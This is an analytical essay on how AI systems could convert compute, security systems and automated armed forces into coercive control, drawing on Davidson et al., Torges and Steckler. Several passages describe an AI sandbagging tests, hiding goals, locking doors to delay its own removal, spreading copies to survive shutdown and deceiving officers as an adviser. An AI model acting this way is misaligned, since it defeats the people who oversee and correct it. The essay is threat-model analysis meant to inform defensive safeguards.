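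A small defence contract can be more dangerous than a large one. A supplier of uniforms could stop deliveries for a year before any soldier had to go without, while a small firm that hosts the software for dispatching aircraft could ground them the same morning it withdrew its service. When a contract comes up for renewal, the clauses to read first cover who hosts the software, who can change it after delivery, and whether the buyer keeps a working copy.

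## Compute and the AI labour it runs

The computers that host an AI system are also a holding if the system decides what runs on them. The industry calls these machines and their specialised chips "compute". An AI system that gains a second data centre can fill it with copies of itself to plan, do research or test software, without having to recruit workers as a company would for a second warehouse.

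In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, extra compute has two effects. It provides more "digital workers" for tasks AI can already do, and it increases the share of tasks AI can do. The extra workers are available almost as soon as the chips are switched on. Increasing the share of tasks usually takes longer, because someone has to train a better model.

An AI that can run copies of itself can use them for a plot's desk jobs instead of recruiting people, who might refuse. Copies also weaken Gans's argument that an AI would be afraid to build specialists with goals of their own, because a copy probably shares most of the AI's goals. However, copies that work for different customers under different instructions may not cooperate.

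### One million to ten billion copies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) estimates how many copies of an AI system the largest AI company could run by 2030. It measures the company's chips in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 10⁸ |
| Operations per second for each chip | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Share of that speed achieved in practice | 40% |
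| Total operations per second | 8 × 10²², or about 10²³ |
| Operations per second of one human brain | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Copies, if AI is as efficient as a brain | 1 million to 10 billion |

The whole range comes from Carlsmith's 2020 estimate for the brain, which spans a factor of 10,000. The other inputs matter much less. If the company had half as many chips, it could run half as many copies, and perfect use of the chips would multiply the total by only 2.5.

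The estimate also assumes that AI will match top human experts while using no more computation than a brain. If AI needed a hundred times as much, the range would fall to between 10,000 and 100 million copies.

Davidson and his co-authors think the upper end, or an even higher number, is more plausible. In their view, recent progress suggests that the lower estimates of the brain's computation are closer to the truth, and they expect AI to help find ways of using less computation. Present-day figures give some support. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which by the same method gives 14,000 to 140 million copies. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated tens of millions, near the top of that range, but only for a narrow set of tasks, and they called their calculation speculative.

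The assumption about chips looks reasonable too. To reach 10⁸ chips by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to multiply its compute by about 2.25 every year, and it quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025. It could still fall short if investors stopped paying for such growth.

An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American worker does about 1,800. Allowing for this, the copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion people. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, so this is between a quarter of the world's research workforce and 2,500 times its size. The company could also run fewer, faster copies. At ten times human speed, each would do a month of human thinking in a day, but the same chips would support only a tenth as many.

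These numbers don't measure force. The ten-thousandth planner probably adds little to a plan, and planners alone can't do physical work such as guarding a gate, however many there are. But having many copies can matter even if none of them is brilliant. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could outnumber people and command more resources.

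The number of copies also grows without new chips. *Economic impact of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A guard who assessed a data centre last year should therefore assess it again, even if it has no new chips.

### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and the equivalent of perhaps 16 million were installed and running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024, and Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

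The companies that develop the leading models use much less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for December 2025, and the last column compares them with the 16 million that were probably running.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
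| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

These shares may rise quickly. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute. If their compute grows a third faster than the world total, they have about 80% within five years.

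Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest single site by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts in November, while the whole city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 946 megawatts. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the two sites is uncertain. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin with more than twice the power of either by 2028.

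OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so another company, sometimes a competitor, can usually switch it off. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. An AI system inside Anthropic could misuse those chips only if SpaceX did not notice or did not object.

Even a developer's own total is a poor guide to how much compute an AI system directs, because customers decide what most copies of a chatbot work on. A system that schedules experiments inside a laboratory may answer far fewer questions, but it decides what a large block of chips does. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training, and that half deserves more attention from anyone guarding against coercive control.

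### Fast through networks, slow through factories

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in all 23 completed runs, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the small network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended.

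The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading this as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). Still, the newer model's median run took about 15 hours, so the conversion time for harm through networks is probably hours or days for a system that already has this ability. The price also suggests that money is no longer much of an obstacle. It matters more who can run such a model without its safeguards, and a guard can ask the company that hosts the model who has that access.

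An intruder in a network can coerce people only if the intruder finds something there that those people cannot do without. They may be able to work manually instead, as Maersk's staff did for ten days in 2017.

Physical force takes much longer. A simple formula gives the time needed to produce a new weapon:

T = D / n + P

If people would need time D for the design and other desk work, AI labour does that work n times faster, and building, testing and delivery take time P, the total is D/n + P. Suppose a drone programme normally takes 24 months, of which 16 are desk work. AI labour that is 100 times faster cuts the total to just over 8 months. Making it 10,000 times faster saves only about five more days. The remaining delay is in the factory, where suppliers, inspectors and workers may ask what the order is for.

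P could shrink as well. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost about $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 once factories make them in large numbers, but someone has to build those factories first. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI expects the physical parts of scientific research to have advanced less than the digital parts by the end of the decade. Compute is therefore far more dangerous to a country whose weapons are already controlled by software, because the slow physical work is already done.

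### Cotra's argument about the leading company

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued in 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, that a leading AI company could come to overpower nations. She begins by observing that police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Similarly, if AI finds flaws in software faster than people can repair them, developers need AI to do the repairs. Auditors need AI to counter AI-run fraud, and armies need it to counter AI-run armies. In time every government would depend on AI for its defence.

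The leading AI companies are now within a few months of each other, so their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI took over AI research and sped it up enormously, a few months would be enough for the leader to build a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Only the leader's own AI could then defend against that system. In Cotra's example, we might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

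Cotra sees two routes to power for an AI company. The company could sell its AI to the police and the army while training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use that AI's labour to develop weapons that threaten the armed forces. Cotra mostly has human leaders in mind, but an AI system that directed the company's compute could follow either route.

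If the amount of useful AI labour multiplies by g every year, a company m months ahead has g^(m/12) times as much as its rival. The contest function converts this ratio into the leader's chance of winning. The table uses a three-month lead and treats AI labour as if it were usable force, which favours the leader.

| Growth per year | Against one rival | Against three equal rivals together |
|---|---|---|
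| 4-fold | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.97 | 0.78 |

The fourfold figure roughly matches the growth in OpenAI's chips, while the thousandfold figure is invented. Three cooperating rivals can stop a leader that would probably beat any one of them if growth is slow, but probably not if it is very fast. Cotra's conclusion therefore holds only if research speeds up a great deal and the rivals and the government do nothing useful during the months when the leader is pulling away.

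The leading AI companies have so far stayed close in capability. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general capabilities index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Claude was ahead on software engineering. Models that anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The UK AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute cautioned in its trends report that this finding doesn't predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

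That caution is important because a small gap on a general index can hide a large one on a particular task. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 in September, only four points below GPT-6 Astra, but it failed every time it tried to compromise the simulated network that Astra compromised on every attempt. A company can have a dangerous advantage at one thing without being far ahead at everything, and a guard who followed only the general scores would miss it.

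The distribution of compute is another reason to doubt that one company could hold off everyone else in the near future. No developer used much more than a tenth of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns even 1% of world GDP. Together, rivals with inferior models could still run far more chips than the leader. This helps them only if more chips can make up for worse models, which Cotra doubts if the leader pulls ahead very fast.

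She considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave them less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. The first rule would give defenders the same AI as the leading company, but it would also give it to criminals. An outside body would have to check compliance with both rules.

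### Data centres as targets

Unlike money, compute sits in very large buildings at known addresses, which makes it vulnerable to attack. In early March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused fires and cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires did further damage. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that such sites are hard to hide, and that their fences, cameras and guards are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

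The effects lasted much longer than the attack. A second group of Amazon's buildings in Bahrain failed in April, taking its whole cloud region there offline. In September the company said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup arrangements to withstand.

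AI data centres are even easier to hit than the sites in the Gulf because they tend to be far larger, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. They cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so New Carlisle alone may be worth more than $50 billion. Emirati officials have discussed putting data centres underground and installing drone defences nearby. Both measures would also make a site harder for its own government to shut down by force.

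A government can usually shut down a data center on its own territory without attacking it, by ordering the owner to switch the machines off or the utility to cut the power. Cutting the power is becoming less effective. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that the developers of the largest planned AI campuses intend to run their own power supply off the grid. Such a campus usually still needs fuel from outside, but officials would have to find and close its gas pipeline too.

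Withholding new chips is a slower constraint. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a holder that began the year with 12% of it and could buy no more would have ended the year with about 4%. A state that can't seize a data centre can still stop chip deliveries to it, if it has time to wait for the holder's share to shrink.

The strikes in the Gulf also show that computing work can survive the loss of the building it runs in. Most of Amazon's customers there resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. An AI system could do the same if copies of it already ran elsewhere. It wouldn't have to hide the copies, because firms routinely spread their software over several regions in case one fails.

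Suppose a system runs on ten equal sites and the state shuts down nine. If the ten sites supported a million copies, 100,000 are left, but if they supported ten billion, a billion are left, which is fifty times the world's research workforce. The uncertainty about the brain therefore affects how thorough a shutdown has to be. Concentrated ownership helps the state, since five companies could switch off most of the world's AI chips. It helps less if the remaining copies run in a country that refuses to cooperate. Any tracking of chips would also have to include small sites as well as famous ones.

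Officials would also hesitate to shut down a large data centre to stop one AI system, because the shutdown might cut off hospitals and ministries that used the same building, unless the government had moved their services beforehand. When the Gulf sites failed, banking apps and corporate services failed with them.

### Scores on the five questions

| Question | Harm through networks | Physical force |
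|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Hours to days if the model already has the ability | Months to years, or much less if software already controls the weapons |
| Human links | Few, mainly the data centre's owner and the staff who control access to the model | Many, including suppliers, factory workers and inspectors |
| Replacement time | Days or weeks for customers with backups elsewhere, months for those without, and some data is lost for good | The same |
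| Removal time | Hours for one site whose owner cooperates, weeks or more if copies run elsewhere, perhaps never if they run abroad | The same for the compute, longer for anything it has helped to build |
| Denial or command | Mostly denial | Command, once the weapons exist |

Compute converts into coercive control faster than money does, and an AI system with money can rent it without the licences needed to buy arms. In the running example, a weight of 0.5 seems reasonable for compute, between 0.1 for wealth and 2 for security systems. Twenty units of compute alone give a usable force of 10, which has about a 0.01 chance of success against the defender's force of 100.

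Compute is dangerous mainly because of what it adds to other holdings. A security network needs people to watch screens, plan routes and pass on orders, and AI labour can replace many of them. If each holding increases the other's effect, with k at 0.1, then 20 units of security systems and 20 of compute give a usable force of 90 and a chance of 0.45. The chance was 0.14 with the security systems alone, and would have been 0.20 if the two holdings were simply added together. Combined with a security contract, 20 units of compute are therefore worth 500 units of wealth, compared with 100 on their own. A guard who finds a large block of AI-directed compute should next check what else the same system runs.

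## Security systems and automated armed forces

A security system controls who may enter a building or use a computer, and an army applies force. An AI system that directs either one already has most of what it needs for coercive control. An AI system that runs a fund would first have to buy weapons, and one that operates a port would have to wait for a city to run short of food. The main protection so far has been that people carry out the orders and some of them would refuse to help with a seizure of power, but automation removes those people.

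### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells software that watches computers for signs of an attack and blocks programs that look dangerous. The software runs in the innermost part of the operating system, so it can stop almost any other program, but an error in it can also crash the whole computer. Shortly after 04:00 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a routine file describing new kinds of attack. The file made the software try to read 21 values when there were only 20, and the computers crashed.

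Microsoft estimated that this happened to 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. But the disruption was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Crashed computers usually couldn't download a correction, so somebody had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Many computers with encrypted disks also needed a recovery key. About 97% of the affected software was running again after six days, and about 99% after ten.

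CrowdStrike didn't need its customers' approval to install the file. Some customers had chosen to receive new versions of the software late, so that others would find the faults first, but that setting didn't cover files of this type. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and to let customers delay them. A staged release would have limited the damage to the first group of computers.

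The outage was an accident, so it is good evidence of how many machines one supplier can reach but weaker evidence of what a hostile supplier could achieve. CrowdStrike published repair instructions within hours. An AI system that had caused the crash on purpose would not do that, and it could choose a more damaging time than a Friday in July. But a supplier can probably do this only once, because customers would remove the software as they repaired each machine. The repairs relied on thousands of technicians with physical access to the computers, so an organisation that had replaced its technicians with AI would have waited longer.

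### Cameras and doors

Surveillance and access control are less dramatic holdings. In March 2021, intruders used one administrator account at Verkada, an American company that sells internet-connected cameras, to access live video from about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals and jails. Each customer had bought a few cameras for its own buildings, but Verkada could view every customer's cameras.

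In a seizure of power, video would mainly make other holdings more effective, by showing where the guards were, which officials had reached their offices and whether a crowd was forming. It would not coerce anyone by itself, but it could discourage people from organising resistance if they knew that someone was watching.

Access control can delay people who come to switch a system off. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The failure also disabled the tools engineers would have used to repair it remotely, and security measures at the data centres slowed the engineers sent to fix it in person. Employees elsewhere reported that their badges no longer opened office doors. An AI system that ran both a data centre and its doors could deliberately delay its own removal in the same way.

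The delay would usually be short. Guards have keys, firefighters can break down most doors, and building codes generally require that people can get out when the power fails. Still, a few hours matter in a seizure of power, because officers are deciding then which side they expect to win. A defence minister who can't get into the command centre can't easily show that the government is still in charge.

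### Torges on the number of nodes

Armies need many officers partly because one person can't give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about military AI, told 80,000 Hours that squads, companies and battalions exist mainly because of the limits of human cognition, and that swarms of robots could work differently. The officers who pass orders down can also refuse them. This check is a side effect of the hierarchy, so automation could remove it without anyone intending to.

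*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published in October by the research organisation Forethought, describes a military as a network of nodes. Each node receives an order from above, divides it into smaller orders and passes them down, so that "take and hold this island" eventually becomes a course for one ship. The network works only if the lower nodes nearly always obey. But soldiers keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top doesn't automatically reach every unit.

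An AI node that always obeys removes this check. Torges finds that AI has already begun to replace people at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft is meant to direct several autonomous drones, replacing human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order, such as to suppress the air defences in a sector, and decides what each of the other drones should do. Further layers could be automated until one person at the top directs an entirely automated force. Whoever then gained control of the top node, or of an AI system occupying it, would control everything below.

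The danger grows long before that point. Torges argues that the danger depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a force has 100 units and someone trying to seize power needs 30 of them. Each node has a 10% chance of going along, independently of the others.

| Who controls the 100 units | Nodes needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
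| 100 officers with one unit each | 30 of 100 | 1 in 40 million |
| 20 AI systems with 5 units each | 6 of 20 | 1% |
| 5 AI systems with 20 units each | 2 of 5 | 8% |
| 1 AI system with all the units | 1 of 1 | 10% |

In every row, the nodes are equally trustworthy and an average of 10 units go along with the attempt. With 100 officers, the number is rarely far from 10, but with one AI system it is either 0 or 100. Most of the protection is gone by the time only 20 nodes are left, so a military could lose it while still employing a fair number of commanders.

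The first row makes people look more reliable than they are, because officers tend to join the side they expect to win. AI nodes could also be more trustworthy than officers. If a single AI system obeyed only one in 1,000 unlawful orders, it might be safer than many human armies. But no one can yet measure a probability that small, and an error in the estimate would apply to the whole force at once.

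### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear command

Governments have faced this problem before with nuclear weapons, which a few people control in each country that has them. Torges groups the precautions those governments developed into three kinds and suggests adopting them for military AI.

Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. It relies on cryptographic authentication, which lets a recipient check who sent an order, and on communications that are hard to tamper with. American nuclear weapons have locks that open only with the right code. These measures defend well against an outsider who forges orders, but less well against an AI system that legitimately holds a position in the chain of command, because that system has valid codes. A drone can check that an order came from the lead drone, but it can't tell from the code whether the lead drone has faithfully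 carried out the general's orders.

Containment limits how much of the force any one node can reach. The crew of a missile submarine can fire only the missiles on board, so a mutiny would be terrible but would not give the mutineers the country's bombers. In the example, dividing the force among 20 AI systems instead of 5 cuts the chance from 8% to 1%. This works only if the 20 systems can fail separately, so Torges also wants to avoid a vulnerability that they all share. If all 20 were copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, they would count as one node and the chance would return to 10%. This is a realistic worry because many existing AI weapons and command systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, as *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out.

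Soundness of command is a check on the order itself: either more than one party must agree before the force acts, or the people or machines lower in the chain of command refuse orders that fail a narrow test such as legality. If a single AI system controls all 100 units and has a 10% chance of issuing an unlawful order, the force has a 10% chance of acting on one. If a human officer must approve the system's orders and would wrongly approve an unlawful one 10% of the time, that chance falls to 1%.

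Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control, and to resist soundness, because it constrains them. Soundness also usually requires their consent. American missile launch rules fit this account, since two officers must act together to launch a missile from its silo, but the president can order the launch alone. The September 2026 court ruling against Anthropic also fits. It rested on the Defense Department's fear that a model might refuse authorised work, and such a refusal is close to what Torges means by soundness.

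Military leaders may resist safeguards less when the worry is about an AI system. A general might accept a rule that a second person must approve any order sending armed drones into the capital, because it would protect against faulty software. The rule would restrain the commander as well as the AI system, but it would be difficult to make it apply to the general too.

### Three risk factors, and what changes if the AI is the plotter

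Torges's analysis builds on the 2025 study of AI-enabled coups by Davidson and colleagues, which is mainly about human leaders who use AI to seize power. It identifies three risk factors:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems that replace soldiers or officials openly obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty:** AI systems appear to serve an institution, but someone has built them to serve another person.
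- **Exclusive access:** a few people have far better AI than everyone else for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The factors reinforce each other. The head of an AI company whose systems obey only him could order them to build secret loyalties into the next generation, which might later run the army's drones. Having better AI than the auditors would help him conceal this.

If an AI system itself wanted power, drones that were truly loyal only to the president would not help it overthrow the president. But a government that wanted such drones would have dismissed the soldiers who might have stopped them, so it would depend entirely on the loyalty being real. Davidson et al. note that a human coup using deceptively misaligned AI, meaning AI that hides goals its makers did not intend, might succeed only until the AI systems took power for themselves.

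The analysis of secret loyalty applies almost unchanged to an AI system with a hidden goal of its own, and the paper compares the two. But nobody planted this goal, so there is no guilty executive to find and no colleague to report him. Auditors also lose a possible clue, since planting a loyalty may require unusual training that shows up in the training data. An unintended goal could develop without leaving that evidence.

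An AI system could also benefit from exclusive access. AI companies use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them to customers, so a system there may have abilities that no defender has yet seen. It might also deliberately do badly on tests, as Davidson and his co-authors fear a secretly loyal model would.

An AI has an advantage over human plotters in coordinating a coup. An officer invited to join has to guess what the others will do. Copies of a single model can predict each other much better, because they would probably make the same decision in the same situation. They may not need a broadcast from a captured radio station to convince them that the others have already joined.

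A coup can succeed without most of the army. According to figures cited by Davidson et al., sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These were small states with a recent history of coups, but a small force could also be enough elsewhere if the rest of the army did not intervene.

### Steckler's objection

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a US Army attack helicopter company, thinks all of this greatly underestimates how hard it is to take over a military. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), published on 30 October, he accepts that poorly controlled military AI is a serious danger but doubts that it leads to AI systems overthrowing governments.

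He describes three ways it might. The AI could take control of weapons a military already has, most likely drones that the military had handed over to it. It could build its own arsenal in automated factories, or persuade people to build one. Or it could keep the armed forces from fighting, by deceiving or threatening the leaders who give orders, or by gaining control of something as frightening as the nuclear arsenal.

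The first route has to work against existing military equipment. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and hundreds of warships. Most of the equipment is under guard, needs a crew and has no internet connection. Steckler's company alone had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. By his account, AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

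Today's drones still need people to operate them. People pilot most of the drones that militaries describe as AI-enabled, and the AI on board is usually a program for a single task rather than a general model like Claude or GPT. Someone also has to switch on a small drone, and a crew has to load a larger one onto its catapult.

An AI system would therefore have to wait until the military had replaced most of its equipment, which militaries do slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it three decades later. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) examines these delays, using autonomous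 drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks.

He grants that a sufficiently capable AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but argues that it would have to overcome all of them while people became steadily more alert to the danger. If a takeover needs six steps and each has a 50% chance of success, all six succeed only 1.6% of the time.

He also worries that dramatic scenarios put off the officers and officials whose help is needed. Many precautions against ordinary accidents with military AI would also make a takeover harder, and he expects them to win support much more easily.

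### Military AI in late 2026

Steckler is right about the hardware. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots throughout the armed forces, according to *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026). The command doesn't exist yet. Congress has to approve it, and the target date is 1 October 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. Earlier in September, President Trump had said he was also forming an "AI Force". Defence analysts on ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* mocked the idea and argued that a separate branch was a poor fit for a technology that every part of the military is supposed to use.

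Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Human pilots fly most of them, but fully autonomous killing has happened on a small scale. AND Magazine's *The Robot-Human War Has Just Begun* relays a New Scientist report of a test about two years earlier, in which Ukrainian forces launched ten drones, with no link to their operators after take-off, to attack whatever they found in an area of the front. The manufacturer said Ukraine never adopted the method more widely.

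Software has spread much faster. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an internal platform for AI models, 54 days after the order to build it. Within about six months, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), it had 1.7 million active users, more than 42% of the department's personnel, who had created 100,000 AI agents for their own tasks. Most of this is probably office work. But *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that the Air Force had already assigned an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base to prepare courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses.

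The US military used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Project Maven has since put its capacity at 5,000 targets a day. People still approved the strikes, but their approval may not mean much at that speed. If 20 officers each work 12 hours a day, they have about 14 minutes for each target at 1,000 targets a day, and less than 3 minutes at 5,000.

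The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation contrasts this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a warning of American missiles, doubted it and did not report it as an attack. Petrov had a single alarm to consider. The Center argues that someone who has to approve a thousand recommendations a day is just rubber-stamping them and hardly counts as a human link.

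The rules allow armed forces to rely on fewer people. A Pentagon directive, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), ARI, an American advocacy group, asks Congress to set a legal minimum. ARI argues that autonomy is most useful when communications fail, but that no human can then step in if the model makes a mistake.

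Oversight has lagged behind adoption. The Pentagon's AI strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of their release. The office that oversees the military's use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Since May the department has authorised eight suppliers of frontier models for its most secret networks, up from one, which helps with containment.

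### Which of Steckler's obstacles will last

Human guards and crews are currently an obstacle to a seizure of power, but that obstacle will slowly weaken. If a military replaces 3% of its force each year with units that need no crew, half the force will be automated after about 17 years, but a tenth will be automated after little more than three. If a tenth can be enough when the rest stays out of the fight, the danger would begin long before most soldiers are gone. The location of the first automated units also matters, because a few hundred armed robots guarding ministries would be more dangerous in a seizure than thousands of autonomous minesweepers.

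The lack of an internet connection may last longer, but it has mixed effects. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume poor or no connectivity in most future operations. Forces that expect jamming have a reason to give each drone more freedom to act alone. The same jamming would stop a central AI system from redirecting the drones mid-battle. The system could prepare them all beforehand only if it had helped write their software, but then they would need no signal. A seizure of power would take place at home, where there may be no jamming.

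Slow procurement is partly a peacetime habit. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, blames America's slow adoption on its institutions rather than its technology, and treats Ukraine as a separate wartime system. Ukraine went from having a few drones to relying on them within about three years of Russia's full-scale invasion. A major war could speed up American adoption in the same way, and would bring pressure to skip tests. But human pilots still fly most of Ukraine's drones, so adopting them quickly doesn't necessarily mean losing human control.

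Steckler's argument that time favours the defenders assumes that warnings continue. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* describes an AI that waits without setting off any alarms. It behaves like today's models, people deploy it ever more widely, and by the time it acts it already does most of the important work. Waiting is risky for the AI, though, because its makers may retrain it or replace it with a model that has different goals. Every copy would also have to behave well for years, and recent models have not been so careful.

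The objection is most open to challenge where it multiplies the chances of unlikely steps. This gives the right answer only if the steps are independent, and several of them share causes. An arms race would speed up procurement, reduce crews and shorten tests at the same time. Suppose the chance of such a race is 20%, and each of the six steps has a 90% chance with a race and a 40% chance without one. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all six is now about 11%, roughly seven times the 1.6% it would be if the steps were independent. These figures are also invented, and a takeover would still be unlikely at 11%, but the example suggests watching for the common cause as well as the separate steps.

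Steckler's third route has the fewest obstacles, because it needs no new weapons. Davidson and his co-authors imagine plotters who hack an AI adviser that most officers use and make it tell them all that the army already supports a coup. An AI system that was the adviser wouldn't have to hack anything. It could also do damage with less obvious lies, such as reporting that a loyal brigade had no fuel. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns of models that behave normally in tests and turn against their operators under a particular condition.

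Human crews protect against this only in part. A crew would probably question an order to surround parliament, because the purpose is obvious, but it has no reason to question an order to stay in barracks. Officers can telephone each other, and having eight suppliers makes it harder for one model to deceive everyone, provided the armed forces use several of them for the same work.

The nuclear version of the third route looks much more distant. China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Michael Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks) that using AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority than using it for planning, intelligence and office work.

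### Scores on the five questions

| Question | Security systems in 2026 | Security systems under heavy automation | Armed forces in 2026 | Armed forces under heavy automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion time | Minutes to disable computers or lock doors | Minutes, including for armed robots on guard | Hours to mislead officers, years to gain weapons that need no crew | Minutes to hours |
| Human links | Few for software, many where guards work | Very few | Thousands of crews, guards and officers | A handful, perhaps one |
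| Replacement time | Days to weeks for software, hours for a door with a key | Months, if no trained guards remain | Hours to go back to paper and radio, months to replace an integrated tool | Years, because the state has to recruit and train soldiers |
| Removal time | Hours for one building, days or weeks for software on many computers | Longer, since the system guards the rooms its own servers are in | Days on paper, months in practice | Unknown, and perhaps impossible without other armed forces |
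| Denial or command | Mostly denial | Command inside the buildings it guards | Mostly denial, by keeping units out of the fight | Command |

The biggest change between the present and heavy automation is in how the state can take a holding away from its controller. To seize a bank account or a port, the state relies on police and, ultimately, soldiers. If the holding is the army itself, the state has to find another force to help it.

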